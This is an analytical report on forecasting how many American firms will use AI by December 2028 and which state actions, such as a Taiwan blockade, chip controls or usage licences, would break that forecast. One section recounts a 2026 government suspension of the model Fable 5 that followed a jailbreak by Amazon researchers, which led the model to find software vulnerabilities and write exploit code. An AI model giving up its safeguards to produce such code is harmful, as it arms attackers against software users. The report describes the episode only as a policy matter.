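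There is little evidence on whether such techniques improve judgement. A 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce found that American agencies had made little effort to test them. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes. A 2018 experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested a different technique, in which analysts score competing hypotheses against the evidence. Analysts trained in it were slightly less accurate than those who were not. Averaging the analysts' answers, after adjusting each person's probabilities to sum to one, reduced the error by 61%.

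This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a checklist will produce better probabilities. Someone looking for boundary conditions instead needs a list that includes whatever eventually goes wrong, and considering more outcomes should help with that. But a key assumptions check is limited by the people doing it, because if they all share an assumption, they may not notice that it is one. Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may even be better than insiders at thinking of changes that could break a plan.

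### Scenario discovery

If the forecast comes from a computer model, a search algorithm can help identify the boundary conditions. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant describes *scenario discovery* as using algorithms to find sets of plausible conditions under which a policy may produce unacceptable results. He and Robert Lempert set out the method in a 2010 article about a proposal to get a quarter of America's electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They ran a model hundreds of times with different assumptions and looked for the conditions in which the policy would be very expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses the same data to show programmers how to apply the method.

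The analyst gives each uncertain input a range, runs the model with many combinations of values, and marks each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then searches for a "box", meaning a set of ranges for a few inputs, that contains many of the failures and few of the successes. The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures left in the box.

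Analysts judge a box mainly by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and *density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail and a box of 150 runs contains 120 of those failures, its coverage is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%, and its density is 120 ÷ 150, or 80%. Analysts use both measures because a box containing all 1,000 runs would have 100% coverage but only 20% density, and a box around a single failed run would have 100% density but only 0.5% coverage. They also prefer boxes that restrict few inputs, because these are easier to understand.

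A very simple model of the running forecast shows how this works. Suppose AI use grows by g points a month, except during L months in which a state action stops growth completely. The share of firms using AI in December 2028 is then

24.6 + g × (26 − L),

and the forecast fails if the result is below 35. Let g range from 0.4 to 1.0, the slowest and fastest paces in the earlier table of trends, and let L range from 0 to 24. If the analyst samples every combination equally often, about 58% of runs fail. These are three of the boxes that an analyst could draw:

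| Growth stops for more than | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 96% | 74% |
| 12 months | 80% | 93% |
| 15.6 months | 61% | 100% |

The forecaster might choose the middle box and state the boundary condition as "no state action stops growth in AI use for more than a year". The failures outside that box combine a shorter halt with slow growth. If growth is 0.4 points a month, a one-month halt is enough to make the forecast fail, but at 1.0 points a month the halt has to last almost 16 months. A planner who considers assumptions one at a time could easily miss these failures, because neither slow growth nor a short halt would make the forecast fail alone.

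The 58% is not the probability that the forecast will fail, because the analyst sampled a two-year halt as often as no halt, even though the halt is much less likely. Scenario discovery leaves out probabilities because it comes from robust decision-making, a wider approach that Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes as meant to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

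No published study appears to have applied scenario discovery to a model of AI progress or deployment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) would be a good candidate. It combines a model of how computing power drives AI development with models of automation and economic growth, and an interactive version lets users try different parameters and policies. An analyst could run thousands of combinations and search for those in which, say, automation falls short of a forecast. For the running forecast, the analyst would also have to estimate how the level of automation affects the number of firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a software model for AI governance that would generate thousands of scenarios and let researchers look for policies that do well in almost all of them.

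The main weakness of scenario discovery is that it can search only the inputs that the modeller included. The simple model above has no input for a rule about filing payroll taxes through an AI assistant, so it could not reveal that such a rule could make the Census figure meaningless. A forecaster can start with a list of conditions instead. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* describes one experiment that began with no analytical model, only a list of conditions that the researchers had drawn up alone and by brainstorming. The table of assumptions could serve as such a list.

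### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute looks for events that would change people's forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming this event had happened, they named another by 2050, and then a third by 2070. The result is a tree in which each branch shows how the probability of extinction would change.

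The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each to produce a shortlist, then forecast the shortlisted questions more carefully. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

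"Informative" here refers to how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. A simple way to measure it is the expected squared change in the forecast. Let Q be the event, q its probability, and F the outcome that the forecaster cares about. If Q happens, the forecast moves from P(F) to P(F | Q), and if it doesn't, the forecast moves to P(F | not Q). Squaring each change and weighting it by its probability gives

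q(1 − q) × [P(F | Q) − P(F | not Q)]².

In an invented example, heavy regulation has a 25% chance of happening and would move the running forecast by 0.40. The value of learning whether it happens is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.40², or 0.030. A blockade in the same example has a 5% chance of happening and would move the forecast by 0.65, so the value of learning whether it happens is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.65², or 0.020. Each value is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their Brier score.

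McCaslin and colleagues used a different measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to proportional changes in small probabilities. They expressed each result as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain by learning the answer to the extinction question. The highest-scoring event for 2030 was one in which AI systems prevent many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Its average score was 3.6%, mainly because it scored 25% for one superforecaster, who gave it only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. With expected squared change, it would have scored about 5% for the same person, so the importance of a rare event depends a good deal on which measure the researcher picks.

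One question, about an AI arms race, would resolve positively if either the American and Chinese governments were both spending heavily on AI, with little research collaboration and similar economic strength, or private investment were very high and no company dominated. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 39% chance by 2030, but it hardly changed their estimates of the chance of extinction. An arms race features in many AI scenarios and might matter more to a forecast of deployment, but an event is not a boundary condition just because it is likely and widely discussed.

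The study was small, and the scores of individual questions did not differ significantly. The screening was also unreliable. The researchers had added to the shortlist two randomly chosen questions that did badly in the first round. When 11 experts rated the shortlist, one of these came second among the questions for 2030, while the other came last among those for later dates. The process took a lot of work, and the team recommends a shorter version for most purposes.

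The method also assumes that people can express their disagreements as answers to the same questions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, another LessWrong post, objects that people who disagree often see the world differently. For example, someone who thinks AI spreads when firms copy one another and someone who thinks it spreads through software updates might give the same probability after a tariff, but for quite different reasons.

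A more serious problem for this report is that an event can be informative without stopping the thesis from applying. Suppose there is an even chance that the Census share will reach 30% by the end of 2027, and that the answer would move the forecast for 2028 by 0.50. This event scores 0.063, twice as much as heavy regulation and three times as much as the blockade. But slow growth in 2027 would be evidence against the thesis about cheap tools and imitation, and a forecaster who listed it as a boundary condition would exempt the forecast from a result that should count against it. After using a conditional tree, the forecaster still has to separate events that would show that the thesis is wrong from those that would stop it from applying.

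### Rare and ruinous events

Assumption-Based Planning and conditional trees give different results for the invented figures on regulation and the blockade. A planner would ask only whether each event is plausible before December 2028 and whether it would force a significant change. Both events qualify, and the planner would probably worry more about the blockade because it would do more damage. With conditional trees, regulation ranks first on the measure of informativeness, and the interview rules might exclude the blockade altogether because its chance is below 10%.

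The methods are more alike when a planner's list gets too long, because Dewar and colleagues then allow planners to cut it by risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by probability. If importance is the size of the change in the forecast, regulation scores 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.10, and the blockade scores 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.03. The conditional tree ranks them in the same order. But Dewar and colleagues advise planners not to cut the list if they can avoid it. They give the example of the Soviet threat in Europe, which did disappear, even though that once seemed so unlikely that planners might have crossed it off.

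Weighting events by probability makes less sense for deciding which boundary conditions to state than for deciding which events to study or watch most closely. Time spent studying a remote possibility is usually wasted, but ranking boundary conditions by the forecaster's own probabilities brings back the judgement about Chinese intentions that a boundary condition is meant to avoid. A reader who thinks a blockade has a 20% chance would give it a score of 0.068, more than double the score for regulation, and a list that left it out would serve that reader badly.

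Plausibility also has problems as a test. Dewar notes in his dinner example that a meteorite strike on a restaurant is plausible in some sense, but if a forecaster listed every such event, hardly anything could refute the forecast. Planners can also be too quick to call something implausible. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismiss the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. Calling an event implausible is a rough judgement of its probability, and it can be as wrong as a numerical estimate.

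A reasonable compromise is to list only scenarios that would seriously damage the thesis and have at least a small chance of happening. The forecast for American firms would then list a blockade even if the forecaster gave it only a 2% chance. It would leave out a ban on training larger models, even if Congress seemed likely to pass one, as long as firms could keep using their existing models.

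## Which state actions would force a revision, and how large would it be?

A forecaster who lists a blockade as a boundary condition still has to work out what number to publish if one happens. That number depends on which input the blockade would change, how soon ordinary firms would notice, and how long the change would last. The inputs that governments can change most directly are chips, access to models, electricity, legal permission and demand.

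### How much growth can the forecast lose?

In early October 2026, 24.6% of American firms used AI, so reaching the forecast of at least 35% by December 2028 requires another 10.4 points. At the middle pace of 0.69 points a month, that takes about 15 of the 26 months available, so the forecast can lose 11 months of growth and still come true. At the fast pace of 1.0 points a month it can lose almost 16 months, and at the slow pace of 0.40 it can't lose any.

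Some state actions would make existing users stop using AI, as well as slow growth. Suppose 35% of firms use AI when a new law leads one in five of those users to give it up. The share would drop to 28% at once, and recovery at the middle pace would take ten months after the law was repealed.

The Census measure also does not capture how heavily a firm uses AI, so a government could halve the AI industry's revenue, or delay its best models by a year, without much changing the share of firms that use it.

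### How likely is a blockade or invasion of Taiwan?

In mid-June 2026, traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). If the monthly risk stayed constant, the chance would be about 20% for the two years to December 2028.

The market price probably overstates the chance of an invasion. A bet against an invasion cost 84.5 cents and would return a dollar after a year and a half if none happened. Someone who wanted to earn 5% a year and got no interest on the stake would have paid that price even if they thought the chance of an invasion was only 9%. Traders had also staked less than $1 million on the question in total.

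American officials have since become less worried. *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (Strom, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 1 October that they now consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They point to delays in military readiness after Xi Jinping's anti-corruption purge, and to Beijing's interest in seeing who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. Xi has told his forces to be able to take the island by 2027, but that is a deadline for readiness, not for an invasion. The election is early in 2028, so one reason for waiting will be gone almost a year before the running forecast ends.

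Experts generally think China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023 and found this ranking in all of them. In a 2022 survey of 64 China experts, 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of an invasion within ten years, and 8% thought the same of an invasion. These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities, and we don't know what each expert meant by "likely".

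At the end of December 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 10% chance of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan by June 2026, down from 24% in October, Benzinga (2025) reported. The contract required China to restrict foreign commercial traffic to Taiwan's main ports or airports by force or the threat of it, and excluded military drills. June passed without a blockade. In November 2026, more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard vessels held an unannounced exercise around the island, according to the commentator Armstrong (2026) in *China Is Rehearsing A Blockade Of Taiwan*. Such an exercise is a poor indicator of a coming blockade, because China would hold it whether it was preparing one or only wanted Taiwan to think so.

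Confident predictions about Taiwan have a poor record. von Sydow mentions an American admiral who thought in 2022 that an invasion could come that year or the next. A former national security adviser said in 2021 that Taiwan had two years before an invasion, and said the same in 2023.

A blockade of Taiwan would not necessarily stop chip exports. In the mildest version von Sydow describes, a "coercive quarantine", China would inspect ships and planes and turn back sensitive cargo but leave the economy running. In the harshest, which comes from Chinese military texts, China would also launch missile strikes, naval raids and cyberattacks. Chips are light and usually leave by air, so they might get out even if Taiwan's seaports were closed. But Taiwan depends on imported energy, and its chip factories can't run without electricity.

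A forecaster might reasonably estimate a 5% to 15% chance that, before December 2028, a blockade or war will halt chip exports for several months. This rough estimate starts from the market's 20% for an invasion, subtracts a good deal for the reasons above, and adds some back for blockades.

### What would firms lose with Taiwan's chips?

Almost all leading-edge chips come from Taiwan. The main alternatives for American companies would be TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. But a blockade would stop only the supply of new chips, and the millions already in data centres would keep running. The forum post mentions this stock only in a footnote, as a possible American advantage if both sides lost their factories, but it matters much more for a forecast that ends in two years.

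Raising the share of firms using AI from 24.6% to 35% would take only about 20% more computing power than current users need, if the newcomers resemble the firms that did not use AI last winter and use as much computing power per employee as current users. The number of firms using AI would have to grow by 42%, but most of the newcomers would be small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment, which implies that the average firm using AI had about twice as many employees as the average firm that didn't.

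Vendors could find much of that without new chips. They could move chips from training new models to serving customers, offer smaller models, or limit their heaviest users. Light users, such as a restaurant that asks for a menu translation once a week, would be among the last customers they turned away.

This spare capacity would run out. Existing customers keep finding more uses for AI, and their growing demand could use it up long before the restaurants arrived. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI chips also lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. Without replacements, the old chips would have to stay in service, and some would fail.

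Suppose, then, that growth in AI use runs at half its normal pace for the first year after chip exports stop, and that it stops completely after that. (Both figures are guesses.) The result depends heavily on when the exports stop:

| Chip exports stop | Months of growth lost | Share in December 2028 at the slow pace | At the middle pace | At the fast pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the deadline | 18 | 28% | 30% | 33% |
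| 18 months before | 12 | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| 12 months before | 6 | 33% | 38% | 45% |
| Never | 0 | 35% | 43% | 51% |

At the middle pace, the forecast would narrowly fail if a blockade started in the summer of 2027, but would hold comfortably if it started at the end of that year. The installed chips account for most of this difference. If growth stopped as soon as exports did, even a blockade beginning a year before the deadline would bring the share down to 34%.

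The table assumes that the thesis about cheap tools and imitation still holds in a weaker form. If Washington started allocating computing power itself, the thesis would no longer apply, and the share could fall well below these figures. A war would also affect demand. The studies von Sydow reviewed predict that trade between China and the West would stop. In a severe recession, firms might cancel their AI subscriptions, or turn to AI because they could no longer afford staff.

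Estimates of the recovery vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first estimate covers competitors matching one company and the second covers a whole industry's output after a disaster, so they could differ even under the same assumptions about the war.

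The choice between them hardly affects the running forecast, because if TSMC's factories were destroyed after April 2027, even a 20-month recovery would end too late to help. The choice would matter more than almost anything else for a forecast of AI use in 2035. A blockade that left the factories intact would be much easier to reverse, since they could start exporting again soon after the ships left.

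### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government made two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unavailable within hours. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

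On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it.

The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that researchers at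 the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, though the directive did not require it to cut them off. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

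The directive almost certainly caused the suspension, which lasted about 18 days, since access ended on the evening the letter arrived and returned the day after the controls ended. The suspension was much broader than the directive's text, so the same directive might do less damage next time. If vendors learn to verify nationality, American firms could keep their access while foreign ones lose it.

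Restoring access made the model somewhat less useful, because Anthropic's new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg article *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

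Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that before the directive, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a technology subject to export control. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allows.

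### Did the directive cross a boundary?

The running forecast assumes that ordinary American firms are allowed to buy and use AI. The directive tested that assumption, but it held. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any firm can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors all stayed available, and a firm that switched to one of them would still have answered "yes" to the Census Bureau. The share of firms answering "yes" kept rising that summer, in line with firms' expectations.

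The same 18 days clearly crossed a boundary for other forecasts. Anyone who had predicted how many German companies would be using Mythos-class models from Anthropic at the end of June would have had to discard the number. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that the countries producing the best models can now withdraw them from everyone else in days.

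For American firms, the estimated chance of a more serious interruption should change. Once both models returned, customers could buy what they could before the government intervened, and Fortune wrote that the market had been reset. But the government had shown that it was willing to use export law against a model, and how fast it could do so. Mayer Brown expects that the department could later publish a general control covering all models above some technical threshold. However, officials spent the two weeks after the directive negotiating a way to end it, which suggests that they had little desire for a long shutdown.

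State action would have to be very broad to change the forecast much. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, new model releases would essentially halt. Even then, firms could keep using existing models. A year-long halt that cut growth in AI use by a quarter would lower the forecast by about 2 points, or three months of growth.

A shutdown of nearly all models, old and new, would be far more damaging while it lasted, but its effect on the forecast would depend on the date because the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. If the shutdown came in June 2027 and lasted 18 days, the share would fall sharply and then recover, with little effect remaining by December 2028. If the same 18 days covered the final survey, the forecast would fail, although nothing about the thesis had changed. A forecaster can guard against this by averaging several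 surveys around the deadline.

The boundary condition could then read: "American firms keep legal and practical access to most general-purpose AI tools, apart from interruptions of less than three months." The June directive would fall well within both limits.

### When a company acts by itself

The forecaster also has to decide whose decisions count as state action. Before any directive existed, Anthropic had chosen on its own to limit its first Mythos model to a group of key partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), so that was a company decision. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, that was state action, because it would not have done so without the letter.

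OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. In late June, at the government's request, the company offered the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. It said it did not want this to become the normal procedure. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, which gave the request more weight. Since the request changed who could use the model, it makes sense to call this a mild state action.

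Because the thesis is partly about what software vendors do, the forecaster has to separate vendors' own decisions from those a government forces on them. If vendors pull their AI features because customers dislike them, or because the features keep making expensive mistakes, the thesis is wrong and the forecaster is responsible for the error. If they pull them because a government has threatened to prosecute, a boundary condition may have failed. A forecaster who counted every pause by an AI company as an outside shock could excuse almost any disappointing result.

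### Controls on chip exports

American controls on chip exports have been in place for years. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in the Chinese economy, finds that they keep the total computing power of Chinese data centres far below America's. Leading Chinese developers repeatedly name this gap as a main obstacle to competing to build the best models. Smuggling, renting chips abroad and copying American models through distillation only partly make up for it.

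China has responded by concentrating on use. Its government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% "penetration" of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to measure, so they aren't comparable with the Census share. But they show that a country short of chips can still push for wide deployment. Chinese developers have specialised in cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers.

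The controls may therefore affect where AI runs and whose models firms use more than they affect how many firms use AI. A factory in Vietnam that can't afford an American model may choose a Chinese one. The suspension of Fable 5 made open-weight models more appealing, because no government can switch off a model that a firm has already downloaded. Even in the United States, companies have begun to give routine work to cheap open-weight models and keep expensive models for difficult tasks.

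Tighter chip controls might leave more chips for American data centres and slightly lower the price of AI for American firms, but they might also provoke China to restrict exports of the raw materials, magnets and batteries that American manufacturers need. Rhodium thinks these restrictions would mainly hurt production of robots and other devices, which firms don't need for tasks such as writing invoices with AI. A US ban on Chinese open-weight models could do more harm by removing some of the cheapest tools, but American vendors would probably keep most of the customers.

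These effects would be slow, because new controls affect chips that companies have yet to buy, and firms that use AI would notice only when prices later changed. The running forecast would probably move by less than a point either way. But a forecast of China's total computing power would need a large revision after each rule change.

### Electricity and the war with Iran

Rhodium describes energy supply and transmission as the main constraints on building AI data centres outside China. Governments control much of both through permits, grid connections and electricity prices. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to its grid.

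Such a pause affects data centres waiting for a connection. Those already connected keep their power, so firms can go on using them, as they can with existing chips. Data centres take so long to build that much of the capacity delayed by a pause in 2026 would not have been serving customers until 2028 or later. Developers can also build in another state if they can find one with spare power.

That last condition may be hard to meet. Marciniak finds that the problem is usually local. A country may have enough electricity overall while a region lacks the power lines and substations to deliver it. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their demand. In parts of west London, where data centres had helped use up the grid's capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they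 might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

If many American states followed Texas, vendors would have less new capacity in 2028 than they had planned. But the small firms that the running forecast depends on would need little of it. Suppose the shortage raised the price of AI tools enough to slow growth by 10% throughout 2028. By December, that would remove a little over one month of growth, or less than a percentage point. A ten-year forecast would be much more sensitive, because all the delayed data centres would have been due to open within that period.

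A war can raise energy prices much faster. By mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for four months, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the export route for Gulf oil, had been disrupted for a long time. TradingPedia reported that Brent crude had just fallen 5% in a day to about $83 a barrel on hopes of peace, but some analysts expected prices in the low $90s into the third quarter because stocks were low and ships needed repairs.

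Expensive oil has only a weak effect on American AI use, because American power stations burn very little oil and electricity is only part of the cost of running a model. If electricity made up 10% of that cost, doubling its price would make AI 10% more expensive to run. Data centres in the Gulf are more exposed to attack and interrupted supplies, but losing some of them would affect American firms only if vendors relied on their capacity.

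The Census figures are consistent with the war having a small effect, since the share of firms using AI kept growing during it. Nobody knows how fast the share would have grown in peacetime, so the war may have slowed adoption. But a forecaster who had listed "war in the Middle East" as a boundary condition would have abandoned a forecast that was still accurate.

### Limits on training and limits on use

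In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. The talks do not limit the training or use of models, so they give no reason to revise the running forecast. Rhodium thinks fear of AI-run cyberattacks is pushing both governments towards common rules on who may use the most capable models. The same fear is also increasing demands in Washington for tighter controls on China, and Beijing is ready to respond in kind.

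If the talks did lead to an agreed slowdown, its effect would depend on what the two governments limited. Training a new frontier model takes a huge number of chips for months. A treaty that capped training would free some of those chips to serve customers, which might make AI tools cheaper for a year or two. The share of firms using AI could even rise slightly faster than before.

A cap on training would reduce adoption later, because some firms that see no use for today's models might have adopted better ones. By 2035, the cap might have held back many of these firms.

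A limit on use would affect firms directly. Suppose that a year before the deadline, when the share has reached 34% at the middle pace, a new law requires a licence for any business use of AI. A third of the firms using AI decide the licence isn't worth the trouble and stop, and no new firms start. The share falls to 23%, about 20 points below what it would otherwise have been in December 2028. None of the blockades in the earlier table has as large an effect, because firms can keep using chips that are already installed, whereas a law can end permission for every firm on the same day.

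Such a law would also make the Census figure less reliable. A firm that kept using AI without a licence would have a reason to answer "no", even in a confidential survey. Repealing the law would not bring every user back at once, because some would have returned to their old software or hired people to do the work.

A treaty on frontier AI would probably not include anything like this. Governments that fear dangerous models have reason to restrict the few companies that can build them, but little reason to inspect ordinary businesses such as restaurants. They might restrict certain uses, such as automated hacking tools, but a firm could give those up and still count as an AI user.

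### Actions that speed deployment

Governments can also make AI spread faster. The European Union has postponed its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. European firms now have another 12 to 16 months to adopt such systems before the full requirements apply.

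This changes an input to forecasts about European firms. It lowers the cost of adoption in 2027, but both new dates fall before December 2028, so a forecaster should not apply the benefit to the whole period. Some firms may adopt a system early and drop it when the duties take effect. Others may have been waiting for clear rules and will now wait longer.

The postponement would have little effect on American firms, because the duties matter only to those that sell or use high-risk systems in Europe, and most do neither. It might save a few software vendors the cost of redesigning their products, but it would probably raise the Census share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

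An American subsidy could have a larger effect. If Congress gave small firms a tax credit for buying AI software and growth doubled for a year, the share would rise by an extra 8 points at the middle pace. The list of boundary conditions should include large subsidies because, although they can't make a forecast of "at least 35%" fail, they can make one come true that would otherwise have failed. At the slow pace, if a few months of growth were lost to some other cause, the forecast would come true only because of the credit. It would then be poor evidence that firms adopt AI to keep up with their competitors.

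### Which actions matter most for American firms?

The actions rank roughly as follows for the running forecast. The effects are in points on the December 2028 share at the middle pace, and they depend on the guesses above.

| Rank | State action | Likely effect | How soon firms notice | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blockade or invasion that halts Taiwan's chip exports until the deadline | 4 to 12 points lower | Over several months | Fairly easily if the factories survive, otherwise 20 months or far longer |
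| 2 | Licence or ban for ordinary business use | About 20 points lower | As soon as the law applies | By repeal, though some users stay away |
| 3 | Withdrawal of most AI models | Very large if it covers the final survey, otherwise small | Within hours | Within days |
| 4 | Large American subsidy for AI use | Up to 8 points higher | Over several months | Easily |
| 5 | Limits on electricity for new data centres | Less than 1 point lower | After a year or more | Slowly, because construction takes years |
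| 6 | Chip export controls, a cap on frontier training, or the EU's postponement | Less than 1 point either way | After a year or more | Fairly easily, except for lost training time |

The blockade ranks first because it is both damaging and reasonably likely. If it has a 10% chance and would lower the share by 8 points, it lowers the expected share by 0.8 points. A licence for business use would lower the share by 20 points, but Washington has shown no sign of wanting one. Even when it acted against Fable 5, Lutnick presented the outcome as strengthening American leadership in AI. At a 2% chance, the licence lowers the expected share by 0.4 points. It would rank first if its chance were above 4%.

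The withdrawal of most models ranks third because it would affect the result only if it lasted or came at exactly the wrong time. The June directive makes such a withdrawal easier to imagine, but also shows how quickly the government can reverse a decision. The subsidy is even easier to imagine, and ranks lower only because it can't make the forecast fail.

A forecaster could leave the last two rows off the list of boundary conditions and adjust the forecast slightly if one of those actions happened. The order would differ for other populations. Chip controls would rank near the top for Chinese firms. For AI use in Europe, the EU's new dates and another directive like the one in June would both matter more than anything that happens to the Texas grid.

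## What if states act because of AI?

Washington issued its June 2026 order against Fable 5 because officials feared what the model could do, so a weaker model would probably have stayed on sale. This is awkward for a forecaster who lists such orders as boundary conditions. A boundary condition should come from outside the thesis, as the ice and steam do in the example of the metal rod. But governments may intervene precisely because AI is advancing or spreading as fast as the thesis predicts, so a more accurate thesis makes its own boundary condition more likely to fail.

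An *endogenous state action* is one caused partly by the AI progress or deployment being forecast. For example, Congress might require licences for business AI after firms replace large numbers of clerks, or China might sabotage an American data centre that is close to producing a superhuman model. Forecasters can't set these actions aside as they would an earthquake, because whether governments act is evidence about AI progress and deployment.

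### Observing a condition and stipulating it

An invented example shows how much this can matter. AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Governments intervene with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. If they stay out, AI use reaches some target with probability 0.9 under fast progress and 0.4 under slow progress. In 1,000 possible futures, that gives:

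| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Governments intervene | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Governments stay out | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Governments stay out and AI use reaches the target | 180 | 180 | 360 |

Governments do not intervene in 650 futures, and AI use reaches the target in 360 of those. The forecast probability of reaching the target without intervention is therefore 360 ÷ 650, or about 55%.

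Now suppose that something makes intervention impossible. All 1,000 futures then count, and AI use reaches the target in 65% of them (450 fast ones and 200 slow ones).

The forecasts differ because learning that no government has intervened is evidence of slow progress, since 450 of the 650 futures without intervention are slow. Someone who simply assumes there is no intervention has learned nothing about progress, and should still consider fast and slow equally likely. If T stands for reaching the target and N for no intervention, statisticians write the first forecast as P(T | N) and the second as P(T | do(N)), where "do" means that somebody sets the condition rather than observing it.

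Learning that governments did not intervene lowers the chance of fast progress, here from 50% to 31%. The gap between the two is that drop multiplied by the 50 points that fast progress adds, or about 10 points. There would be no gap if governments were equally likely to intervene at either speed.

The forecast given no intervention can also be higher than the stipulated figure. A government that worries about falling behind may subsidise AI when progress is slow, so the absence of a subsidy would suggest that AI was doing well. If the two probabilities of intervention in the example were swapped, the forecast given no intervention would be 75%, above the stipulated 65%.

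### What does "absent state action" mean?

A forecaster who writes "absent state action, there is a 65% chance of reaching the target" stipulates that states do not act. The AI Futures Project also stipulates a condition when it assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A government deciding whether to intervene needs this kind of forecast, because its own decision to stay out would not give it new information about AI.

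But anyone who checks the forecast later can only look at what happened. If a forecaster made many such forecasts and readers scored those where governments stayed out, the targets would be met in 55% of them. The forecaster would look overconfident despite having answered the stipulated question correctly.

A conditional prediction market gives the 55% figure. Its tickets work like de Finetti's bets. They pay $1 if they win and are refunded if a government intervenes. Refunds happen in 350 futures, and progress is fast in 300 of those, so the market tends to cancel the tickets that had the best chance of winning. The remaining tickets are worth 55 cents, and a trader who paid 65 cents would lose money on average.

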